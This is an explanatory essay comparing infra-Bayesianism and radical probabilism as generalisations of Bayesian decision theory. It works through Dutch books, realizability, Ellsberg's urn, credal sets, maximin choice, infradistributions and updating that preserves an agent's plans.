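# Infra-Bayesianism and Radical Probabilism: Two Ways to Generalise Bayesian Decision Theory

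## What does Bayesian decision theory assume, and where do the assumptions fail?

Bayesian decision theory is the standard mathematical account of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions under uncertainty. The agent has one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and a utility function that scores outcomes, and it revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Two lines of work generalise the theory, both starting from assumptions that an agent of limited size cannot meet. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent hold a set of distributions at once. Radical probabilism, a view of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that Abram Demski has since connected to reasoning about mathematics, keeps one distribution at a time, but the agent need not always revise it by Bayes' rule.

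### Belief, evidence and choice

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and they call the credences that an agent holds before the evidence arrives its prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditioning, the Bayesian way of learning, as a simple procedure: drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose a scientist is testing a theory which entails that starlight will bend during an eclipse. She gives credence 0.2 to the theory being true, 0.3 to the theory being false and the light bending anyway, and 0.5 to the theory being false and the light going straight. The light bends. The 0.5 falls to zero, the other two credences double to 0.4 and 0.6, and the ratio between them stays as it was. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in one line, with H for the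 hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E) = 1 · 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.3, and leaving an umbrella at home is worth 10 when it is dry and 0 when it rains, then leaving it has expected utility 7. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 in any weather, so the agent leaves it at home. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history of past actions and observations. Each hypothesis h now describes a whole environment, and the agent picks the policy π that maximises the sum, over all h, of P(h) times the expected utility of π in h.

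### Dutch books

The probability axioms require that no credence be negative, that tautologies get credence 1, and that the credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the two credences when A and B cannot both hold. The usual argument for obeying them is about betting. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, and will buy or sell bets at prices proportional to its credences. It pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. It has spent $105 and will collect $100 whether or not A is true. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. If the two credences summed to less than 1, a bookie could guarantee the agent a loss by buying the tickets from it instead of selling them.

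Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the Dutch book argument its classic form between the world wars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955: within a restricted class of bets, no combination guarantees a loss to an agent whose credences satisfy the axioms. How much this establishes is still in dispute. An agent can decline to bet. An incoherent agent can also be guaranteed a gain if the two parties to the same bets swap sides, so the argument needs careful wording to stop the gain from cancelling the loss. Ramsey and de Finetti took the loss as a symptom of inconsistency, which is more plausible than reading the argument as a warning about losing money to bookmakers.

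Infra-Bayesianism rejects the argument's premise that, for each proposition, an agent has a single price at which it would either buy or sell a bet on it. The argument gives no reason why an agent must have such a price.

### Five assumptions about changing one's mind

All of this concerns credences at a single moment. Philosophers have extended the betting argument to conditioning as well, though the extension needs a bookie who knows beforehand how the agent will update. Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, breaks the standard view of belief change into five assumptions:

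1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, its beliefs obey the probability axioms.
3. Empiricism: the only reasons for changing beliefs are observations, that is, propositions that the agent learns.
4. Certainty of observations (Demski's phrase is "dogmatism of perception"): once the agent has observed a proposition, it believes it with probability 1.
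5. Rigidity: learning about a proposition leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged.

Certainty and rigidity, for an agent whose beliefs are coherent, already force Bayes' rule. Write P for the probabilities before the agent observes E, and Q for those after:

Q(H) = Q(H and E), because Q(E) = 1 leaves no probability for "H and not E";

Q(H and E) = Q(H | E), because dividing by Q(E) = 1 changes nothing;

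Q(H | E) = P(H | E), by rigidity.

Empiricism is the further assumption that only observation can legitimately change a belief, so every legitimate change is an application of Bayes' rule. Jeffrey called the resulting doctrine dogmatic probabilism. Under this doctrine, an agent may not revise a belief after an hour's thought unless it has also observed something new.

### Realizability

Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses that the prior already contains. The formula multiplies by P(H), so a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there. Learning theorists therefore often assume realizability, which means that the agent gives the true environment positive prior probability, however small. Game theorists say that such a prior has a "grain of truth".

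In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, Brittany Gelb cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that, in the realizable setting, the predictions of an agent that sticks to one policy eventually match the true distribution of events. The agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under a policy it never tried.

Even without realizability, a Bayesian agent's predictive loss is bounded relative to that of each of its hypotheses. In *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Scott Garrabrant suggest treating each hypothesis as an expert and its probability as the trust that the agent places in it. If the agent gives hypothesis h prior probability π(h), its overall probability for any sequence of data e is at least π(h) · h(e), where h(e) is the probability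 of that sequence according to h. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total predictive loss can exceed that of h by at most log(1/π(h)). For an expert with a prior of one in a thousand, the excess is less than 10 bits over the agent's entire life. The bound holds whether or not any expert is right, so defenders of the standard theory can fairly cite it.

However, it covers little beyond prediction. Demski and Garrabrant note that, without realizability, the posterior (the probabilities after the evidence) can oscillate forever, the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may be wrong. The situation is worse for action. AIXI is an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment, and all known results on how well it acts assume that the true environment is one of those. Nobody has shown how well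 it acts when that assumption fails.

An agent inside the world is very unlikely to meet the condition. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described the classical agent as an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world. If the agent is part of the world, an exact model of the world must contain an exact model of the agent plus everything else. Appel and Kosoy (2020) argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that if the environment has greater computational complexity than the learning algorithm, no hypothesis the algorithm can feasibly compute describes that environment perfectly. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity.

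A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning need not require simulation. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a number to any network of points and lines. On one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another; on the other, it is the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No known method computes either number efficiently for all large networks. Yet a learner who may choose the network can tell which hypothesis is true with one query, by submitting n points with every pair connected, since the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. A reply in the same thread accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and says it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a learnable class of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it makes the non-realizability of the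 physical world a judgement about what anyone could write down rather than a theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that realizability, which is merely unrealistic in ordinary machine learning, can be inconsistent in games between agents. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each predict the other's move perfectly and play the winning reply. If the first is going to play rock, the second plays paper, but the first foresees paper and plays scissors, and the second foresees that too. No pair of definite moves makes both predictions correct. A construction called a reflective oracle restores consistency by randomising wherever a paradox would otherwise arise, but it requires agents with unlimited processing power.

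### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

*Radical Probabilism* uses a small example to show the effect of a missing hypothesis. An agent considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads with probability 1/3 or with probability 2/3, and gives each a prior of 1/2. The coin is actually fair.

Each head is twice as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. After any number of tosses, then,

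odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(heads − tails)

The base-2 logarithm of the odds is the number of heads minus the number of tails. If the coin is fair, each toss moves this number up or down by one with equal probability, so it follows a random walk and, with probability 1, returns to zero infinitely often. At every return the agent is back at its prior of 1/2, and the next toss raises the probability of one hypothesis to 2/3 and lowers the other to 1/3. The posterior therefore jumps by 1/6 infinitely often and never converges. The walk also gets arbitrarily far from zero in both directions. When there have been ten more heads than tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the agent is over 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. Later it will be just as sure of the other hypothesis, which is also false.

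The agent usually becomes extremely confident. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed the same set-up with hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, prompted by suspiciously high probabilities in Bayesian studies of evolutionary trees. They calculated that the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in 27.2% of datasets with a thousand tosses, 8.8% with ten thousand, and only 0.9% with a million. In the other 99.1% of million-toss datasets, the agent is nearly certain of one hypothesis, and chance determines which one, since the tosses carry no information in favour of either.

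The problem can arise even when the two hypotheses are not equally wrong. When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42, which is slightly nearer the truth, the posterior favoured the better hypothesis in the long run. But after a thousand tosses, the worse one still had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of this stayed above 1% until the number of tosses passed 11,600.

Demski offers two replies on behalf of the orthodox Bayesian. The first is that an agent with this prior is certain that the coin is not fair, so it need not care how its method behaves in a world it has ruled out. This is consistent, but it gives up any claim that the method works in the actual world. The second, better reply is that a sensible prior would include the fair coin, and that Bayesian learning converges whenever the class of hypotheses has a best member. For instance, Laplace's rule of succession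 starts from a uniform prior over all biases, predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), and learns any fixed bias. Gelb notes that even when the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the rule settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do.

Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every long run, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, which then does not appear at all in the next run. The prediction swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 forever. One can add hypotheses about runs, but a critic can find a sequence that defeats those too. Demski leaves open whether the critic can always do this, though he reports a theorem, with many caveats, that no computable prior guarantees convergence once the observations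 are rich enough to include logical combinations of one another. A larger class of hypotheses does not always help either. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, recall an earlier result for a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional model, in which the posterior forever keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses, though which bad hypothesis it favours keeps changing.

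In a remark that Gelb quotes, Kosoy says the problem is that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The belief is false, but the agents give it probability 1, so no amount of evidence can change it.

### Knowing every consequence, and scoring every outcome

The formulas rest on two further idealisations. The first is logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Under the strong form of the axioms, an agent must give credence 1 to every necessary truth. For example, its credence that a particular 300-digit number is prime must be either 1 or 0, because arithmetic settles the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person with no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 than with full confidence, yet if the sentence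 is a logical truth, a credence of 0.5 exposes her to a sure loss.

The standard theory still fails if an agent does the mathematics gradually and conditions on each theorem as it proves it. Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that a computer could run therefore starts with a prior that contains no correct hypothesis, and its credences about mathematics fluctuate as it proves more theorems, much as they did with the coin.

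The theory also idealises utility by assuming that an agent can work out the utility of each outcome, which it must do to average them. The axioms don't guarantee that it can. For example, a utility function might depend on whether a certain program ever halts, and no general procedure can determine whether any given program halts.

Infra-Bayesianism and radical probabilism depart from different assumptions on Demski's list. Kosoy said in AXRP's episode 14 (2022) that she and her colleagues devised infra-Bayesianism to deal with non-realizability. It drops the single distribution in static rationality and makes each hypothesis a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. For example, a hypothesis might require only that every second bit of a sequence be 0. The agent then has Knightian uncertainty about the other bits, meaning that it assigns them no probabilities, and it judges each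 policy by the worst case the set allows. Radical probabilism keeps the single coherent distribution at each moment but drops empiricism, certainty of observations and rigidity, so no fixed rule determines how today's probabilities become tomorrow's.

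## How does infra-Bayesianism represent belief with a set of probabilities?

In a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player will draw one ball at random. When people choose between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black, they usually bet on red. When they choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow, they usually bet on black or yellow. The puzzle has become a standard example of Knightian uncertainty because the player knows the chance of red but has no basis for assigning a chance to black.

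No single prior produces both choices. An agent that maximises expected utility prefers red to black only if P(red) > P(black). It prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). A dislike of financial risk does not explain the choices either. Every bet has the same two payoffs, $100 and nothing, so the agent should simply want the better chance of winning.

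Now suppose the agent considers every distribution that fits what it knows. Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability q between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − q. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Bet | Expected value | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | q | 0, when q = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | 1/3, when q = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

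Ranking the bets by the last column gives the usual preferences, red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The worst value of q differs from bet to bet, so no single pessimistic distribution can replace the whole set. For example, someone who assumed that the urn held no black balls would think "red or yellow" certain to win and would choose it over "black or yellow".

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

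The distributions in this example form a credal set. The set is closed, meaning it contains its limit points (here, q may equal exactly 0 or 2/3), and convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The urn has only 61 possible compositions, from zero to sixty black balls, and the credal set fills in the gaps between them. Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that filling the gaps never changes a decision. A bet's expected value under an average of two distributions is the average of its expected values under each, so it cannot fall below the smaller one.

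The lower expectation of an action is its smallest expected utility over the credal set. The maximin rule tells the agent to choose the action whose lower expectation is highest. With K for the credal set and U(a) for the utility of action a, which depends on how the world turns out:

choose the a that maximises min { E_P[U(a)] : P in K }

This has the same mathematical form as a game against an opponent who sees the agent's choice and then picks the distribution. Appel and Kosoy call this imaginary opponent Murphy. In Kosoy's account, Murphy only represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities. No real opponent need exist. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation, and it will often be higher when there is no such opponent.

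An agent of this kind has different prices for buying and selling. It would pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 if the ball is black, since q may be 0, and it would not sell such a ticket for less than about 67 cents, since q may be 2/3. It declines to trade at prices in between. A bookie cannot build a Dutch book from the bets the agent accepts. Each bet has a non-negative expected value under every distribution in the set, so their sum does too, and a sum with a non-negative expected value cannot lose money in every outcome.

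The gap between the prices depends on the width of the set. Kosoy works through another of Ellsberg's examples, with two urns of 100 balls. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture of the two colours. People typically value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value both bets less for the unknown urn. A Bayesian's values for two $100 bets on the same urn, one on each colour, must add up to $100. If an agent's credal set lets the chance of red in the unknown urn range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent values each bet on that urn at $40 and each bet on the known urn at $50.

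### Which preferences fit the rule

Infra-Bayesianism took these ideas from an older field called imprecise probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Isaac Levi with helping to establish sets of probability functions as representations of belief, and Peter Walley with a standard theory of lower expectations. Kosoy told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that she had probably heard only the general idea when she started. She regards the application to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, as the main novelty, along with a generalisation of the sets.

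The axioms behind the maximin rule come from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an agent's preferences and ask when they amount to maximising the minimum expected utility over a set of priors. Several of their conditions also appear in expected utility theory: the agent can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an option that is worse however the world turns out. Two others separate the theory from the Bayesian one, and the three-colour urn illustrates both.

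Uncertainty aversion requires that, if an agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. The bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent holds, its chance of winning is q/2 + (2/3 − q)/2 = 1/3, whatever the proportion q of black balls. A maximin agent can therefore gain by randomising, which a Bayesian agent never does.

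Certainty-independence weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under the original axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must still prefer f after each is mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option h. Ranking bets on the urn by their lower expectations violates this axiom. Red has a lower expectation of 1/3 and black has 0, but mixing each equally with yellow reverses the ranking, giving 1/6 for red and yellow and 1/3 for black and yellow. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only when h is constant, meaning that its value does not depend on the draw. Mixing in a constant option provides no hedge, so it does not change the ranking.

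An agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of priors such that the agent ranks options by their minimum expected utility over the set. If the agent is not indifferent between all options, its preferences also determine the set uniquely.

One can accept credal sets without accepting the maximin rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies two rules to the same set of priors. Under a unanimity rule, which goes back to Truman Bewley, one option ranks at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. That rule cannot rank red against black, because red is better when q is below 1/3 and black is better when q is above it. The maximin rule always gives a ranking, but only because it settles disagreements between the priors by comparing each option's lowest expected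 utility. An agent that must act needs some way of settling them, but the set does not determine which one.

### Partial models

In the urn example, the credal set represents missing information about sixty balls. In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set is more often a partial model, meaning a hypothesis that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For the earlier hypothesis that every second (even-numbered) bit of a sequence is 0, the credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to those bits being 0. Any weighted average of two such distributions is also in the set, so the set is convex.

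A bet that pays 1 if bit 2 is 0 has a lower expectation of 1. A bet that bit 3 is 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet that bit 3 is 1, because for each bet the set contains a distribution under which it is certain to lose. The agent therefore relies on the even bits and bets nothing on the odd ones.

Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not put a prior over everything in the set. Doing so averages the members into a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. If the average treated them as tosses of a fair coin, for example, the agent would be certain that the fraction of 1s would approach one half, and it would be wrong if the bits came in ever-longer runs of 0s and 1s. The credal set makes no prediction about the odd bits. It contains distributions that no program can compute, though a single line describes the whole set.

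Partial models can have unknown parameters for the agent to learn. Kosoy imagines a city that must time its traffic lights. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are unknown constants. How that total divides between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves. Each pair of values for the constants defines a credal set containing every distribution of traffic with those two expectations. A learner can estimate the constants and set the lights for the worst division of the trips, without modelling why people prefer the beach on a given day. In Kosoy's medical example, the hypotheses fix the probability of one symptom given two others, but leave the probability of one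 of those two open.

For an agent that acts, a hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set over possible histories. Appel and Kosoy prefer this to a plain list of environments because such a list can contain redundant members. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions and then sees 0 or 1, and its list contains one environment that always produces 0 and another that always produces 1. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome copies the action, makes no difference because both outcomes were already possible whichever action the agent takes.

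### From credal sets to infradistributions

A credal set is enough for an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance. An agent that updates as it goes must also keep account of the branches it has ruled out, or it may abandon a plan that was optimal at the start. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor, and b is a constant, with neither λ nor b negative. Its value for a utility function f is

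λ · E_μ[f] + b

Roughly, λ is the initial probability of the agent's present branch, and b is the expected utility from the branches now ruled out. If μ is a fair coin, λ is 0.5, b is 0.3, and f is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the value is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55.

An infradistribution H is a set of a-measures that meets a few conditions, and its lower expectation E_H[f] is the infimum of these values over the set. (The infimum is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum whenever there is one.) Utilities run from 0 to 1. The conditions are as follows:

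- H is non-empty, closed and convex, as a credal set is.
- H is upper-complete: it already contains everything that one could add without lowering the infimum for some f. For instance, raising b in one of its members gives another member. Technically, the additions include measures with negative parts, provided that b is large enough to compensate, but the members that determine the infimum have none.
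- A small change in f produces only a small change in E_H[f].
- H is normalised: E_H[0] = 0 and E_H[1] = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the utility functions that are constant at those values.

Upper-completeness gives each belief a unique representation, because any two different upper-complete sets assign different lower expectations to some utility function. Normalisation is the counterpart of requiring probabilities to sum to 1. It requires the infimum of b over the set's members to be 0 and the infimum of λ + b to be 1.

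One can normalise a set of a-measures by subtracting E_H[0] from every b and then dividing every λ and b by E_H[1] − E_H[0]. For the single a-measure above, this removes the 0.3 and then divides by 0.5, which leaves an ordinary fair coin. The constant b therefore matters after normalisation only when it differs between members. Normalisation fails when E_H[0] equals E_H[1], in which case the agent's worst-case value is the same whatever it does. A Bayesian has the same problem when conditioning on an event of probability zero.

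An infradistribution can express beliefs that no credal set can. For example, a coin might be certain to land heads under one a-measure, with λ = 1 and b = 0, and certain to land tails under another, with λ = 1/2 and b = 1/2. Together the two a-measures satisfy the normalisation condition. A bet that pays 1 on heads has value 1 under the heads measure and 1/2 under the tails measure, so its lower expectation is 1/2. If the prize is halved, both values are 1/2 and the lower expectation stays the same, whereas with a credal set, halving every payoff always halves the lower expectation.

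One can also drop the set and keep only the function h that takes each utility function f to its lower expectation. This function never falls when f rises, it is continuous, it gives 0 for the constant 0 and 1 for the constant 1, and it is concave:

h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p · h(f) + (1 − p) · h(g), for any p between 0 and 1

The coin flip between the bets on black and yellow is an example of this inequality, with 1/3 on the left and 0 on the right. The inequality holds because each a-measure assigns a mixture the average of the values it assigns to the two parts, and the lowest of these averages cannot be less than the average of the two lowest values. The translation also works in reverse. Any function h with these properties can be recovered by taking the infimum over all pairs whose value for every f is at least h(f).

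Kosoy told Filan that she finds this description more elegant. It treats a probability distribution as a rule for taking expected values. An infra-Bayesian belief must satisfy the inequality, but the two sides don't have to be equal, as they are for a probability distribution.

Ordinary probability is the case where the set has a single relevant member, a distribution with λ = 1 and b = 0. The infimum over one value is that value, so the maximin rule reduces to maximising expected utility. Aryal and colleagues checked this in software on a two-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out at unknown rates. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent one a-measure containing a Bayesian agent's prior. With matched random seeds, the two agents' results were identical in all four environments tested.

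### Two ways to combine hypotheses

An agent with several hypotheses can combine them with or without weights. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.8 under hypothesis A and between 0.1 and 0.3 under hypothesis B. For a bet that pays 1 on heads, the lower expectation (the minimum expected payoff) is 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B.

In a weighted mixture, also called a classical mixture, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability, which serves as its weight. The combined set contains the weighted average of every possible pair of one member from A and one from B. With equal weights, the chance of heads lies between 0.35 and 0.55. The lower expectation of the bet is 0.35, the average of 0.6 and 0.1.

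A Knightian mixture has no weights. The agent pools the members of both sets and fills in the gaps between them, so the chance of heads can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The bet's lower expectation is 0.1, the smaller of the two sets' lower expectations. An agent with the weighted mixture would keep the bet if offered a sure 0.3 instead, while an agent with the Knightian mixture would take the sure payment. Raising the weight on A to 0.9 would increase the bet's value to 0.55 in the weighted mixture, but its value in the Knightian mixture would still be 0.1.

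Infra-Bayesian agents normally use both kinds of uncertainty, with a prior over the hypotheses and a worst case inside each. Write h(π) for the credal set that hypothesis h assigns to policy π. The agent picks the π that maximises

Σ_h P(h) · min { E_ν[U] : ν in h(π) }

which is the Bayesian formula with a minimum in place of the expected utility under each hypothesis.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

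A rule that looks only at the worst case recommends paralysis if the credal set contains every distribution, because the lower expectation of an action is then its worst possible payoff. An agent using this rule would value 99 of the 100 tickets in a lottery no more than a single ticket, since it could lose with either.

Infra-Bayesians reply that the width of the set is part of the hypothesis. Suppose a second hypothesis limits each ticket's chance of winning to between 0.5% and 2%. Under that hypothesis, holding 99 tickets has a lower expectation of 0.98 and holding one has a lower expectation of 0.005. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of only 0.1 and leaves 0.9 on the hypothesis that anything may happen, the totals are 0.098 and 0.0005. The uninformative hypothesis adds zero to both totals, so the agent prefers the 99 tickets because of the informative one. The agent assumes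 the worst only among the probabilities a hypothesis allows, and it can have many hypotheses that allow a much narrower range.

The reply shows that an infra-Bayesian agent need not be paralysed, but its caution can still lose it a lot of reward. Two experiments by Aryal and colleagues illustrate this. In one, the agent chose between two arms of a bandit. It knew only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities might change at every step. It always chose the second arm because its minimum probability was higher. It would not have switched even if the first arm had repeatedly paid more, which Aryal and colleagues defend by arguing that an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same ranges would also have chosen the second arm.

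In the other experiment, one arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was safe or risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median regret, measured against the best policy for the true world, was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did equally well, but one that wrongly put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median regret of 609.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew the odds. The arms differ by an average of 0.4 a pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times.

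The formalism did not force this result. A designer could have put weights of 99 to 1 on the safe and risky worlds, and the infra-Bayesian agent would have acted like the well-informed Bayesian. The theory can express either state of belief, but it does not determine which uncertainties should get weights and which should get a set, or how wide the set should be. The description of Ellsberg's urn states the limits of the set, but for the physical world someone has to choose them. The lower expectation guarantees nothing if the set is so narrow that it excludes the truth, and its guarantee is true but useless if the set is too wide. A sceptic may suspect that any hypothesis narrow enough to be useful would have to be almost as detailed as the complete descriptions that Bayesians cannot supply. Infra-Bayesians are betting that the world has some simple properties that take little computation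 and are worth exploiting, but no theorem about credal sets can establish that it does.

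## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update without abandoning its own plans?

In an ordinary environment, a Bayesian agent does equally well whether it draws up a complete plan at the start or decides what to do as evidence arrives. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency. An agent with a credal set can lose this property if it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which is the most obvious way to learn.

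### Conditioning each distribution separately

The agent again faces Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. One ball is drawn, and the agent wins 1 if it is yellow. If it is not yellow, someone tells the agent, who then bets on red or black, also for a prize of 1.

The agent can plan its bet before the draw. If q is the probability of black, a plan to bet on red wins with probability 1 − q, which may be as low as 1/3. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever q is, so a maximin agent plans to bet on black.

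Now the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and conditions each distribution on the news:

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q), which lies between 1/3 and 1

P(black | not yellow) = q / (1/3 + q), which lies between 0 and 2/3

The lower expectation of red is now 1/3 and that of black is 0, so the agent drops its plan and bets on red, even though it knew it might hear this news and had already worked out its best response.

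Betting on red is the better plan if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls, so the switch is not a guaranteed loss. But by the agent's original standard, switching lowers its guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. Before the draw, it would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, since without the news it would stay with black. A Bayesian choosing bets on an urn would never pay to avoid free information.

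adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, points out that separate conditioning also ignores how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If q is 0, the chance of hearing "not yellow" was only 1/3, and if q is 2/3, the agent was certain to hear it. After conditioning, the two distributions sit in the set on equal terms. Economists call this method full Bayesian updating. Under a rival method, maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability. Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, describes a range of rules between the two, in which the agent discards distributions that fall below a threshold of likelihood and conditions the rest.

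Maximum-likelihood updating happens to preserve the plan in this example, because it keeps only q = 2/3, which makes black the better bet. If yellow pays nothing, however, a plan to bet on red wins with probability 1/3, and a plan to bet on black wins with probability q, which may be 0, so the agent should plan to bet on red. Maximum-likelihood updating still keeps only q = 2/3, so the agent switches to black. The agent starts with the same credal set and hears the same news in both versions of the game, but its best plan is black in one and red in the other. A rule that uses only the set and the news must therefore break one of these plans.

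Appel and Kosoy use a coin game to show what such a rule leaves out. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" earns more in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to decide what to say when the coin lands heads.

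| Planned reply to heads | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Once the coin has landed heads, each reply earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that considers only the rewards still to come is indifferent between them. This agent leaves out how it would have fared on tails, which contributes 0.5 to its expected value in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It hasn't lost any information about likelihoods, since both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2.

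### Keeping account of the other branches

The infra-Bayesian rule stores the missing information in the a-measures (λμ, b). Aryal and colleagues write its first step as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L equals 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, g gives the payoff of each outcome, and μ(...) is the expected value under μ. The term λμL removes the probability of the excluded outcomes without scaling up what remains, so a distribution that gave the observation low probability carries less weight. The agent adds λμ((1 − L)g), the expected payoff from the excluded outcomes, to b.

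The second step is to normalise the set as before, subtracting c₀ from every b and then dividing every λ and b by c₁ − c₀. Here c₀ is the set's lowest value when every remaining outcome pays 0, and c₁ is its lowest value when every remaining outcome pays 1.

In the urn, each distribution starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. After the news, it keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and q on black. Yellow had probability 2/3 − q and paid 1, so b becomes 2/3 − q. The two bets are now worth

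red: 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is at least 1/3

black: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3

These are the values the agent calculated before the draw, and it still bets on black. Normalisation changes nothing here, because c₀ is 0 and c₁ is 1.

It does change the numbers in the coin game. After heads, both environments have a weight of 0.5, while b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. This makes c₀ equal to 0.25 and c₁ equal to 0.75. After normalisation, "tails" has a lower expectation of 0.5 and "heads" has one of 0. The values before and after the update obey a simple equation:

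value of the whole plan = c₀ + (c₁ − c₀) · value of its continuation after the update

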